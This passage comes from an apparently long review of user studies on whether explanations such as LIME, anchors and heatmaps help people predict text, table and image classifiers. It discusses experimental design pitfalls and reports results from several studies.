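Their own results show how much people can improve without explanations. The no-explanation group had three sessions, each with five new examples and a test on seven new images. On photographs of huskies and wolves, its average score went from 55.7% to 66.2% and then 62.9%. On the leaves, it went from 70.1% to 76.8% and then 78.6%. Some of this is noise, since the group had only about 30 people. They also kept getting new examples, whereas Hase and Bansal's participants saw the same ones twice, so practice may have mattered less in the earlier study. Still, a rise of seven to ten points is as large as many effects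 researchers hope to find.

The advantage of testing the same people twice is precision. With separate groups, random assignment makes the groups equally able only on average, and the leftover differences add noise to the result. If σ is the standard deviation of people's scores and there are *n* people in each group, the standard error of the difference between two groups is

σ√(2/*n*)

If the same *n* people take both rounds, and ρ is the correlation between their first and second scores, it is

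σ√(2(1 − ρ)/*n*)

Baer and colleagues used separate groups and planned for a standard deviation of 17.3 percentage points. With 50 people per group, the standard error of the difference between two groups is about 3.5 points, and they calculated an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 8.6 points. If 50 people had taken both rounds instead, and their two scores had a correlation of 0.5, the study would have had the same chance of detecting a difference of about 6.1 points with half as many people. Scores varied more than planned in the group with the most accurate heatmaps. That group scored 6.6 points higher than the group with the next most accurate heatmaps, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.7 points lower to 14.8 points higher, so 102 people were too few to establish which group did better.

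Hase and Bansal benefited less from this advantage than they might have, because they spread 39 tests over ten combinations of explanation and dataset. Their 95% confidence intervals extended roughly 8 to 13 points on either side of each estimate. They also gave everyone the same items within each dataset, which kept differences in difficulty from affecting the comparison. But they noted that this widened the intervals, because each extra participant added less information.

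Repeated testing is also subject to regression to the mean. A group that does badly in the first round through bad luck will probably do better in the second, and this improvement can look like the effect of an explanation. Hase and Bansal checked for this and found that the largest gains in their study came from groups whose first scores were above average or very close to it.

The objection about practice casts doubt on any claim that an explanation raised scores by a certain amount. It matters less for comparisons between explanations, because everyone had the same practice. Where Hase and Bansal found no clear gain, practice if anything strengthens the finding, since it should have raised the second score.

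Separate groups also let researchers test a new explanation method on a new group and compare the results with those from earlier groups. Colin and colleagues put the cost at about $50 per method for each of their three experiments.

In their 2018 study, Ribeiro and colleagues had each person use LIME on one dataset and anchors on another, so nobody saw the same dataset with both kinds of explanation. But the round without explanations still came first, so practice could account for some of the gain. A control group that did both rounds without explanations would show how much. The extra comparison adds noise, though. If people's scores in the two rounds have a correlation of 0.5, this design is no more precise than testing two separate groups of the same size once.

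Researchers still use the fixed order. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 volunteers predicted a language model's answers first without explanations and then with them, so practice could explain a small gain there too.

### Forgetting the examples

People might also score low because they forgot an explanation they had understood, not because the explanation was poor. Hase and Bansal's participants could not look back at the examples while making forward predictions, and some said they found it hard to remember what they had learned.

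Colin and colleagues kept the five examples from the current session on the screen during the test. To check whether people were paying attention, they made one test image in each session a copy of one of these labelled examples, and they excluded anyone who got it wrong.

If participants can see the examples while they guess, they can find the one most similar to the test image and copy its label. This can work quite well even if they don't understand why the classifier gave that label. The no-explanation group can do the same, so the comparison between groups is still fair, but the scores are harder to interpret. The screen also has room for only a few examples, and those from earlier sessions disappear.

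### Paying closer attention

A heatmap might help just because it makes people look at a picture for longer. To test this, Colin and colleagues gave another group heatmaps that had nothing to do with the classifier. These marked the parts of an image that stand out visually, such as a bright object on a dark background. If extra attention were enough to raise scores, this group should have done better than the group without heatmaps.

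In each session, it did one or two points better on the leaves and 1.5 to 5.2 points worse on the huskies and wolves. Colin and colleagues concluded that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The differences are small for groups of this size, but they suggest that attention alone cannot explain a large gain from a real heatmap.

Using irrelevant heatmaps as a control requires another group of participants. That group cannot replace the one that sees no explanations, because an irrelevant heatmap may distract people and lower their scores. If it lowers them by five points, a real heatmap that has no effect will appear to raise scores by five points.

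In Baer and colleagues' study, four groups saw heatmaps that covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the part of the line that determined the class. The groups with 70% and 55% coverage scored 54% and 53%, close to chance. The study had no group without heatmaps, so Baer and colleagues could not tell whether the less accurate heatmaps contained no useful information or drew people's attention away from the right place.

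### Wrong options that are easy to rule out

When a classifier has hundreds of labels, researchers usually offer participants a short list. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, showed crowd workers photographs that an image classifier had mislabeled, along with the correct label, and asked them to pick the wrong label it had given from five options. Participants could not score well by choosing the correct label, but random guessing would have been right 20% of the time.

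A participant who chooses whichever option looks most like something in the picture will often be right without knowing anything about this particular classifier. People who saw no explanations picked the classifier's wrong label out of five options 81% of the time in one experiment and 73% in another. The wrong label was often related to the picture. In one photograph, for example, the classifier had apparently mistaken the dome of a restaurant for the canopy of a rickshaw. The four other options were random picks from the classifier's 1,000 labels, and most had nothing to do with the picture. High scores also leave little room for explanations to help, since even a perfect explanation could add only 19 percentage points to a score of 81%.

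Researchers can choose more plausible options, such as labels for similar-looking things or the labels the classifier scored next-highest. But choosing among such similar options may be too hard. If the classifier gave "basset" a score only slightly higher than "bloodhound", even someone who understands the classifier well may have to guess. The score also depends on how the researchers chose the options, which makes studies hard to compare. Colin and colleagues avoided lists by using only two similar classes at a time, but this meant that participants could expect to score 50% by guessing.

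Counterfactual questions can also be too easy. In the 2026 study with 28 volunteers, many follow-up questions were close to the original, and people often got them right by assuming that the language model would give the same answer. Before seeing any explanations, they were right 82% of the time when the follow-up changed a word of degree, such as from "all" to "some", but only 36% of the time when it reversed an assumption in the question. A study's average score can therefore depend heavily on the mix of changes it uses.

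### Skipping the hard items

Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 participants to make a prediction only when they were very confident, and otherwise to answer "I don't know". They measured accuracy only on the attempted items. On income records, after seeing one explanation, people with anchors were right every time but attempted only 43.1% of the items, while people with LIME were right 68.3% of the time and attempted 89.2%.

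Whether LIME or anchors scores higher depends on how skipped items are counted. If they count as wrong, LIME is ahead, with about 61% of all items correct compared with 43% for anchors. If people had tossed a coin for each skipped item, anchors would be ahead, with about 72% compared with 66% for LIME. Accuracy on attempted items alone favours explanations that apply to very few inputs, because people can skip the rest.

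Hase and Bansal therefore made participants answer every item. This tests each explanation in the same way, but it adds random guesses to the results and discards information about whether participants know when an explanation doesn't apply. Ribeiro and colleagues thought that letting people recognize this was one of the main advantages of anchors. A loan officer who knows that an anchor doesn't apply can check the case instead of making a guess that may cause harm.

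Whether a score counts declined questions can change what a gain seems to mean. In one test in the 2026 study, a language model, GPT-3.5, predicted GPT-4's answers and was allowed to decline. In one condition, reading GPT-4's written reasoning raised the share of all questions that GPT-3.5 predicted correctly from 48% to 81%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 84% to 88%, so most of the gain came from attempting more questions.

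The same study combined the two approaches for its human volunteers. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and then had to choose "yes" or "no", with instructions to give the lowest rating if they were only guessing. Researchers can then score every item and still separate guesses from predictions people had reasons for, if people can judge their own confidence.

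## Do explanations help people predict text and table classifiers?

Explanations have sometimes helped people predict text and table classifiers, but several experiments have found no clear gain. In 2020, Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation while guarding against label leakage and against participants giving the true label instead of the classifier's prediction. Their study is still the usual point of comparison for later work.

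### Hase and Bansal's experiment

The experiment used two small neural networks. One labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The other used census data such as age, occupation and marital status to label each person as earning more or less than $50,000 a year.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, because some of the explanations involved probabilities. Each worked with one dataset and one kind of explanation, and ten of them took a second test with a new dataset and explanation. After a few exclusions, this gave 39 tests and 2,166 responses. The five kinds of explanation were:

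- **LIME:** five words or table entries with their weights, and a baseline score to which the weights are added
- **Anchor:** an if-then rule that almost guarantees the label
- **Prototype:** the stored example most similar to the input, with the features that mattered most to the resemblance
- **Decision boundary:** a series of edits that changes the label, with the classifier's score after each one
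- **Composite:** a combination of the other four

Prototypes required a slightly different classifier, which gives each input the label of its nearest prototype. This classifier was about as accurate as the original networks.

In the forward test, participants predicted the classifier's outputs for the same new inputs before and after they studied explanations of 16 examples.

The counterfactual test had two rounds. In the first, participants saw an input, its true label, the classifier's output and an altered version of the input, and predicted the output for the altered version. In the second, they answered the same questions while also seeing an explanation of the original output. A program altered the inputs by changing one to three entries in a census record or replacing a few words in a review with related ones.

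The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after participants saw explanations, with 95% confidence intervals. The columns for reviews and income records combine both tests, and the columns for the two tests combine both datasets, so each response appears in two columns.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
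| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | **+11.3 ± 8.8** | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | **+9.5 ± 8.6** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only the two results in bold are statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy on income records by 11.25 points (± 8.83), and prototypes raised it in the counterfactual test by 9.53 points (± 8.55). Seeing several explanations together did not clearly help, although Hase and Bansal had expected the explanations to complement each other.

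All five changes in the counterfactual test were positive and averaged about six points, while those in the forward test averaged about zero. This may be because participants could see the explanations during the counterfactual test but had to remember them in the forward test. Hase and Bansal suggest this reason for prototypes, which may help only when shown next to the input they explain. Seeing the same questions a second time could also have contributed.

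### What the intervals can show

An interval of 9 points on either side corresponds to a standard error of about 4.6 points. Suppose an explanation raises accuracy by 5 points, from 65% to 70%, which could well be useful in practice. A study of this size would have only about a 19% chance of producing a statistically significant result. The true gain would have to be about 13 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

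The lack of a clear gain is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is useless. For anchors on film reviews, for example, the interval runs from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 11. The results make very large gains unlikely, though, since no interval for film reviews extends above 15 points.

The two positive results could also be due to chance. If none of the explanations had any effect, each comparison would still have a 5% chance of being significant. With ten independent comparisons, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The table contains 20 comparisons, though they overlap. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so even ten comparisons would require a p-value below 0.005. The p-values were 0.014 for LIME and 0.032 for prototypes.

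Significant results from small studies also tend to be too large. When the interval extends 9 points on either side of the estimate, only estimated gains above 9 points are significant. If the true gain were 5 points, any significant estimate would be more than 1.8 times the true gain.

Each result also came from very few people. Hase and Bansal collected at least three full tests for each combination of dataset and explanation, then gave the remaining participants the composite. LIME's result on income records therefore depends on a handful of students, and one who was unusually good at using weights could have raised it by a few points.

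### Two film reviews

In one counterfactual question, the classifier had labelled the sentence "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" positive. Participants had to say whether the label would change if the sentence became "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". The label stayed positive. Among participants who saw LIME or prototype explanations, three of six answers were right before the explanations and five of six were right afterwards.

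LIME gave "funny" and "moment" positive weights, which added up to 1.04 with the baseline, and gave "sucks" a weight of only −0.23. The alteration kept both positive words and replaced "sucks" with another mildly negative word, so a reader could work out that the label would probably stay the same. The prototype was a review that said a film "isn't a great movie, but it's a perfectly acceptable widget". The altered sentence kept this pattern of a complaint followed by "but" and faint praise.

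The other question began with "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", which the classifier had also labelled positive. The new version was "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", and this time the label changed to negative. Only seven of 13 answers were right after the explanations, and none of the methods improved on the earlier round.

The anchor was the single word "bittersweet", meaning that similar sentences containing it would almost always be labelled positive. The altered sentence no longer contained the word, so the rule did not apply. An anchor is a sufficient condition for the label, but answering this question required a necessary one.

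LIME's explanation was misleading here. It gave its five words weights smaller than 0.04 and put the baseline at 0.91, which implied that changing those words would have little effect. But three of them were changed in the new sentence, and the label changed too. The decision-boundary explanation showed a different negative sentence, "A sappy film, simple in link but unique with human events", but participants could not tell whether it resembled the new sentence in the ways that mattered to the classifier. The prototype was a review of another film, with no words marked as important.

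The altered sentences were often ones nobody would write. Hase and Bansal kept them because the classifier still has to label them, but people who predict its labels well on such sentences may not do so on ordinary reviews.

### Ratings of the explanations

Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the classifier's reasons for its output. LIME had the highest average rating on both datasets, 4.8 for film reviews and 5.4 for income records, but it raised participants' accuracy on film reviews by only one percentage point.

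Hase and Bansal then checked whether people answered counterfactual questions correctly more often when they had rated the explanations highly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. For income records, the range was −2.6 to +5.3. They found no evidence that ratings predict correct answers, but noted that they had not ruled out a link. A true difference of 4 points per rating step would fit both ranges and add up to about 16 points between ratings of 2 and 6.

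### Predicting and editing fake hotel reviews

Hase and Bansal showed participants the classifier's outputs only for inputs they had chosen themselves. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) let participants try their own inputs. Their classifiers sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake, a task on which people are right only about 60% of the time, so participants had few firm expectations to confuse with the classifier's behaviour. One classifier was a logistic regression based on word counts, and the other was BERT, a much larger neural network already trained on a great deal of other text. Both were right almost 90% of the time.

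Participants first guessed the classifier's label for a review. They then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the classifier's confidence in its label and, if possible, change the label. The new label and confidence appeared within seconds of each edit. Participants could rephrase the text or remove incidental details, such as by changing "My husband and I" to "We", but they could not change what the review said about the hotel.

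The study split 173 crowd workers into groups of about 25. Each worker went through 20 training reviews, with explanations for all but the control groups, and ten test reviews without explanations. A test review followed every two training reviews, so that workers had less time to forget what they had learned. They made an average of 7.5 edits per review, so each saw the classifier's output for about 225 different texts.

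Most of the explanations highlighted words in a review. For BERT, some groups saw highlights from LIME or from integrated gradients, a method that adds up the output's sensitivity to each word along a path from a blank input to the actual text. For other groups, Arora and colleagues trained a simple "student" model to imitate BERT by adding up one fixed weight per word. The student matched BERT's label on 88% of the reviews collected for this purpose. One group saw highlights based on the student's weights, and another also saw lists of the 20 words most strongly associated with each label.

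The table gives the results for BERT. The last two columns cover only the test reviews, which people edited without explanations.

| Explanation during training | Correct predictions | Labels changed by editing | Average fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
| Student's weights | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
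| Student's weights and word lists | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

None of the explanations clearly improved people's predictions. The evidence is somewhat stronger than in Hase and Bansal's study because the intervals are narrower. For LIME, the estimated effect was zero, plus or minus about 5.5 points, so a gain of 10 points is unlikely.

In the editing task, by contrast, people who had seen the word lists changed the label 18.7 points more often than the control group (interval 10.8 to 26.6). This estimate adjusts for differences between sets of test reviews. The student's weights alone may have helped, but the interval for their effect ran from −0.8 to 15.4 points. Integrated gradients helped only during training, while the highlights were in view, and LIME did not help.

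For the logistic regression, the explanation was the classifier's own weights, so it was completely faithful. People changed the label of 36.7% of reviews when they could see the weights, compared with 8.2% in the control group. On the test reviews, where the weights were no longer visible, they changed 16.0%, compared with 15.0% in the control group. Confidence fell about three points more with the weights, a borderline result whose interval just includes zero. People predicted correctly 54.5% of the time with the weights and 53.1% without them, barely better than guessing.

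Arora and colleagues argue that people could learn to edit reviews but not to predict their labels because a prediction requires combining everything in the text, while an edit can succeed with knowledge of just a few words. Someone who has learned that the classifier associates "my" and "family" with fake reviews can remove those words and lower its confidence in that label. She may still not know whether the rest of the review would lead the classifier to label it genuine or fake.

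The fall in confidence is also a finer measure than a right or wrong answer, since it can register a small improvement that leaves the label unchanged. But the classifier's confidence stayed on screen during the test, so people could succeed partly by trial and error. The control group could do this too, so trial and error cannot easily explain the advantage of the word lists. About one in five edits involved a word from the lists, even after the lists had disappeared. This is good evidence that people had learned some useful associations, though remembering a list of words is a modest kind of understanding.

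LIME failed even though people paid attention to it. In their first edit to a review, 67% of participants who had seen LIME replaced a word from the fifth that it highlighted most strongly, a higher share than for any other explanation. But edits to these words lowered BERT's confidence less than edits to the words that integrated gradients or the student's weights had highlighted.

### The earlier success of anchors

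Ribeiro and colleagues reported a much more encouraging result in 2018. Their 26 students looked at ten of a classifier's outputs without explanations, then at one explanation, then at two. The students predicted the output for ten new inputs before the explanations and again after each round of them, and they could answer "I don't know". One dataset was the same census records that Hase and Bansal later used. The other described people released from prison, and the classifier predicted whether the police would arrest them again.

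The table shows how often students were right when they made a prediction, with the share of inputs they attempted in brackets. The remaining columns give the product of the two figures, which is approximately the share of all inputs they predicted correctly.

| Explanations seen | Income: right when attempted | Income: right out of all | Re-arrest: right when attempted | Re-arrest: right out of all |
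|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% (79.6%) | 44% | 83.1% (63.5%) | 53% |
| One from LIME | 68.3% (89.2%) | 61% | 98.1% (55.4%) | 54% |
| One anchor | 100.0% (43.1%) | 43% | 97.8% (24.6%) | 24% |
| Two from LIME | 89.9% (78.5%) | 71% | 72.9% (63.1%) | 46% |
| Two anchors | 87.4% (62.3%) | 54% | 95.8% (45.4%) | 43% |

After seeing one anchor on the income data, students were right on every input they attempted, but they gave only about 56 answers, and no more correct answers overall than they had without explanations. After two explanations, they did slightly better with LIME than with anchors, even on the inputs they attempted. On the re-arrest data, students who saw two explanations did better with anchors on the inputs they attempted, but neither method raised the share of all inputs that students predicted correctly by more than about one percentage point.

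Anchors had a clearer advantage in speed. After one explanation on the income data, students took 13 seconds per prediction with an anchor and 28.5 seconds with LIME. Checking whether a rule applies is quicker than adding up weights, and 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors. Students also used anchors to predict a model's answers to questions about two photographs. They were right on 93% and 99% of the questions they attempted, but they attempted only about three in ten.

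Some anchors apply to so few people that they are almost useless for prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a married blue-collar worker whom the classifier placed just above the $50,000 line. Almost any change to his record would have changed the label, so his anchor had nine conditions, including his age range, race, education and country.

Hase and Bansal found a small and uncertain gain of 5 points for anchors on income records, but they required participants to answer even for the many inputs to which no anchor applied. The 2018 result is therefore compatible with theirs.

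### Newer studies, with explanations in view or from memory

Two experiments from 2025 and 2026 found that people predicted classifiers substantially better with explanations, but in both, people could see the explanations while they made their predictions. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a text classifier that scores each input on 20 recurring concepts and computes its label from those scores. The explanation highlights the passages that match each concept. With these highlights, people's accuracy in predicting the classifier's labels rose from 80.8% to 98.3% on beer reviews and from 70.8% to 86.7% on news articles.

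These gains are much larger than any in the 2020 study, but label leakage could account for part of them. Explanations from three older methods also raised accuracy on both datasets. Sun and colleagues chose these two datasets because people had done worst on them without explanations, which left the most room for improvement.

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, compared predictions that the same people made with an explanation in view and from memory. The 340 participants predicted the outputs of small neural networks that judged the quality of wines or whether mushrooms were edible. The explanation was a decision tree, a list of weights or a mixture of the two, and it described the whole classifier rather than a single output. Everyone made 40 forward predictions and learned the right answer after each one.

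With the decision tree in view, people predicted the classifier correctly 78.7% of the time on mushrooms and 74.8% on wines. From memory, they were right 63.9% of the time on both. The tree agreed with the classifier on 90% of the items, so anyone who followed it perfectly would have scored 90% without understanding the network any better. For weights, accuracy did not differ significantly between having the explanation in view and working from memory. People remembered weights better than trees on the wine data, scoring 72.3% from memory.

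Participants then tried to change the classifier's label by altering one entry, a version of the editing task. On wines, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with trees. On mushrooms, the difference was not significant. The better format depended on both the data and the task. Every group in Bin Rawshan and colleagues' study saw explanations at some point, so the study cannot show how much explanations helped overall. The researchers also excluded 300 other people who failed questions about how to read the explanations, which suggests that many ordinary users would do worse.

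In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) ran a related experiment with a model that predicts house prices, so its output was a number rather than a label. They randomly gave 236 people one of three kinds of explanation or none. One kind showed ranges of changes to a house that would lead to a different price. While people could see these ranges and the model's estimate, they judged the true price better than the group without explanations. When people could no longer see either, no group was significantly better than another at predicting the model's estimate.

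The explanations in these experiments may have been inaccurate as well as hard to remember. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) ruled out inaccuracy by using a classifier simple enough to explain exactly. The classifier added up a positive or negative score for each word in a restaurant review, so it made systematic mistakes with negation, such as labelling "Wasn't good..." as positive. People studied 20 examples with no explanation, highlighted words or a bar chart of the same scores, and then predicted the label for new sentences. Some could also type in their own sentences.

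Neither the type of explanation nor the use of this interface had a significant effect on correct predictions, although groups of 25 people were too small to rule out a modest one. People rated the classifier as more predictable when they saw highlighted words than when they saw bar charts. Across all 200 participants, these ratings had almost no correlation with correct predictions (*r* = 0.05), similar to the 2020 result for ratings. But when Schuff and colleagues adjusted for trust and other factors, people who found the classifier more predictable predicted it somewhat better. People who trusted the classifier more were worse at predicting it.

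## Do heatmaps help people predict an image classifier?

Heatmaps have clearly helped people predict some image classifiers, but in other experiments they made no measurable difference or made people's predictions less accurate. They helped most with a classifier that relied on the background of pictures, and not at all with one that confused two species of fox. A heatmap marks a region of the picture without describing what in that region matters, which may be enough to predict the background classifier but not the fox classifier.

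### Feedback and heatmaps

Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) worked with a 2016 model that answers questions about photographs in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* The model picks each answer from a fixed list of 1,000, so it is in effect a classifier. Two of its regular quirks are that its answers often depend only on the first few words of a question, and that it may give the main colour of the whole picture when asked about the colour of a small object.

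Each of the 280 crowd workers either predicted whether the model would answer correctly or tried to pick its exact answer from a list. Each worker had a single question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", with 50 practice pictures and 50 test pictures. Some workers got feedback after every practice guess. In the exact-answer task, the researchers paired questions with pictures at random, so the question often made no sense for the picture and workers could not do well just by giving the true answer.

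| Strategy or group | Will the model be right? | What exactly will it answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the most common response | 58.3% | 13.4% |
| Giving the model's most common answer to that question | – | 31.4% |
| Workers without feedback | 62.7% | 21.3% |
| Workers with feedback | 75.8% | 51.1% |

Feedback raised exact-answer accuracy from 21.27% to 51.11%. Someone who had learned only the model's most common answer to their question would have scored about 31%, so learning that answer accounts for roughly ten of the 30 points gained. Workers also learned finer patterns, such as that the model answers "What time is it?" with words like "daytime" rather than a clock time, and that it counts people badly and relies on the general layout of the scene.

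Some groups also saw one of three explanations: a heatmap of the model's attention to the image and the words of the question, a Grad-CAM heatmap, or a bar chart of the model's confidence in its five most likely answers that didn't name the answers. Chandrasekaran and colleagues showed explanations to some groups throughout, to others only during practice, and to others, who had received no feedback, only during the test. None of these groups differed significantly from people who worked under the same conditions without explanations.

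The 280 workers were split into at least ten groups, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain of a few points. The groups were still large enough to reveal the effect of feedback, though, and any effect of heatmaps was much smaller.

The heatmaps and the bars may have failed for different reasons. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also trained small neural networks to predict when the model would be wrong. A network given the five confidence values was right 61% of the time, barely better than always answering "correct", so the bars contained little usable information. A network given the question and the Grad-CAM heatmap was right 73% of the time. The heatmaps may therefore have contained information that people could not extract, although the network learned from far more than 50 examples and may have relied mostly on the question. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they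 found it easy to imagine patterns in the explanations.

### Guessing the wrong label

The 150 crowd workers in Shen and Huang's 2020 study had no practice with the classifier. It was right on 79% of photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, but the workers saw only photographs it had got wrong. They knew the correct label and had to pick the classifier's wrong label from five options.

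Workers in the heatmap condition saw five maps at once. Three blacked out all but the most important 20%, 40% or 50% of the image. The fourth was a Grad-CAM heatmap, and the fifth came from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over many slightly noisy copies of the image.

In the first experiment, workers' accuracy was 0.81 without heatmaps and 0.73 with them. But each condition used a different set of 100 photographs, and most workers took part in both. The set shown without heatmaps included more photographs in which the classifier had confused two similar-looking things, and these errors were the easiest to guess without heatmaps. This probably does not explain the gap, because weighting each kind of error by its share of all 200 photographs still leaves a difference of about eight percentage points.

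The second experiment fixed both problems by using the same 200 new photographs in each condition and letting each worker take part in only one. The gap remained, with accuracy at 0.73 without heatmaps and 0.63 with them. The table breaks these results down by the apparent cause of the classifier's error.

| Apparent cause of the error | Photographs | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
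| Part of the object looks like something else | 44 | 52% | 57% |
| The label fits another object in the picture | 20 | 71% | 74% |
| The whole object looks like something else | 112 | 84% | 66% |
| The label fits the surroundings | 18 | 59% | 41% |
| The "correct" label was itself wrong | 6 | 77% | 67% |
| All | 200 | 73% | 63% |

Heatmaps made people's predictions significantly worse on two kinds of error, those where the whole object looked like something else and those where the label fitted the surroundings. The first kind accounts for about 95% of the net loss, partly because it was so common.

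The random wrong options probably explain much of this, since workers could often find the classifier's label by picking the option that looked most like the picture, without knowing anything about the classifier. Heatmaps gave them five more pictures to interpret, three of which hid at least half of the photograph. Some workers may have looked for an option that resembled a highlighted patch and overlooked the obvious one. With more plausible wrong options, matching options to the picture would have worked less well, and heatmaps would have done less harm by interfering with it.

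This explains the errors caused by surroundings less easily. In one example, the classifier labelled a bathroom "shower curtain" although it contained no curtain. A heatmap that marks the rest of the bathroom should be useful, yet accuracy on such errors fell by 18 points. This figure comes from only 18 photographs, but the first experiment found a 21-point drop on a similar number.

Shen and Huang suggested that the heatmaps might be inaccurate, especially where the classifier itself fails, or that the differences between maps might be too small for people to notice. Everyone in the heatmap condition saw all five maps together, so the study cannot show whether a single map would also have done harm.

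### Huskies, leaves and foxes

Colin and colleagues (2021) gave people a chance to learn how a classifier behaves before testing them. They recruited 1,150 crowd workers for three experiments and analysed the results of 723. Most of the exclusions they describe were for failing simple checks, including a practice round in which people had to use heatmaps to work out a rule. The results therefore apply to people who pay attention and can read a heatmap, who may or may not be a minority of ordinary users.

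Each experiment used a different classifier with two labels. One distinguished huskies from wolves by whether the background was grass or snow. Another sorted leaves from two plant families by their veins or edges, which lay people would not think to examine. The third was a standard ImageNet classifier that often confused red foxes with kit foxes. In each of the three sessions, participants saw heatmaps on the five examples but not on the seven test pictures.

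Colin and colleagues measure the benefit of an explanation as a ratio. Let *f*(*x*) be the classifier's output for a picture *x*. Let *h*₁(*x*) be the guess of someone who has studied *K* examples with explanations, and *h*₀(*x*) the guess of someone who has studied the same *K* examples without them. Then

Utility-*K* = P(*h*₁(*x*) = *f*(*x*)) / P(*h*₀(*x*) = *f*(*x*))

where P is the probability over new pictures. By the third session, participants had studied 15 examples. On huskies and wolves, people who had seen Grad-CAM heatmaps were then right 84.1% of the time, and people who had seen none were right 62.9% of the time, so

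Utility-15 = 84.1 / 62.9 = 1.34

A value of 1 means that the explanations made no difference. The highest possible value depends on how well people do without explanations. It is 100/62.9, or 1.59, here, but only 1.27 for leaves, where the no-explanation group reached 78.6%. This makes utility scores hard to compare across datasets, so the table gives the accuracies.

The heatmaps came from six methods. Four start from each pixel's gradient, which measures how much a small change to that pixel would affect the score for the label. The plain gradient map shows the size of this effect, gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value, and SmoothGrad and integrated gradients average the gradient in different ways. Occlusion covers one patch of the picture at a time and records the change in the score. Grad-CAM uses a coarse grid from late in the network. Each cell in the table gives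 the percentage of correct predictions in the three sessions, and bold marks methods with significantly better results than no explanation.

| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7, 66.2, 62.9 | 70.1, 76.8, 78.6 | 58.8, 62.2, 58.8 |
| Plain gradient | 53.9, 69.6, 73.3 | **83.2, 88.7, 82.4** | 61.7, 60.2, 58.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 67.4, 72.8, 73.2 | **82.5, 82.5, 85.3** | 59.4, 58.3, 58.3 |
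| SmoothGrad | **68.7, 75.3, 78.0** | **83.0, 85.7, 86.3** | 50.3, 55.0, 61.4 |
| Grad-CAM | **77.6, 85.7, 84.1** | 81.9, 83.5, 82.4 | 54.4, 52.5, 54.1 |
| Occlusion | **71.0, 75.7, 78.1** | 78.8, 86.1, 82.9 | 51.0, 60.2, 55.1 |
| Gradient × input | 65.8, 63.3, 67.9 | 76.5, 82.9, 79.5 | 50.0, 57.6, 62.6 |

On huskies and wolves, the six methods' average advantage over no heatmaps was about 12 points in the first session and 13 in the third. People without heatmaps apparently did not work out the background rule from 15 examples. On leaves, the average advantage fell from 11 points to less than five because the group without heatmaps caught up, so on this task heatmaps mostly helped people learn faster.

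No method helped people predict the classifier on the foxes. In the third session, people who had seen heatmaps were right 58.3% of the time on average, compared with 58.8% for people who had not.

The best method also changed with the task. Plain gradient maps were among the least useful for huskies but among the most useful for leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that this depends on the size of the features. A plain gradient map breaks a large area, such as a snowy background, into scattered dots, which people may not recognise as one thing. Veins and leaf edges are already fine details, so the map looks less noisy. Grad-CAM marks broad areas, so it suits snow but may not show that the edge of a leaf is the important part. Colin and colleagues proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and it still needs to be tested in an experiment that deliberately varies feature size.

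### Where the classifier looks and what it sees there

Colin and colleagues' main explanation for the fox results is that heatmaps show which parts of an image matter to a classifier, but not which features of those parts matter. If a map marks the snow behind an animal, people can see at once that the snow matters. If it marks the edge of a leaf, they can compare the leaf edges of the two families. But if it marks a fox's ears, people can't tell whether the classifier responds to their size, shape or colour. If the maps mark the ears of both species, they don't help people predict the label.

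Colin and colleagues checked whether the fox heatmaps were less faithful or more complicated than the others, but neither difference could explain the failure. They then cut out the areas that the heatmaps marked as most important for each label and scored them with a program that gave higher scores to areas that looked more alike. The scores were 0.24 to 0.31 for huskies and wolves, 0.28 to 0.44 for leaves and 0.38 to 0.41 for foxes. In general, heatmaps were less useful when the marked areas looked more alike, as the explanation predicts.

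This support is fairly weak because the three experiments differ in the classifier, the pictures and the difficulty of the task, any of which could affect both the scores and the usefulness of heatmaps. One result also goes against the idea that heatmaps stop helping above a certain level of similarity. Integrated gradients scored 0.41 on leaves, as high as any method scored on foxes, but still helped people significantly.

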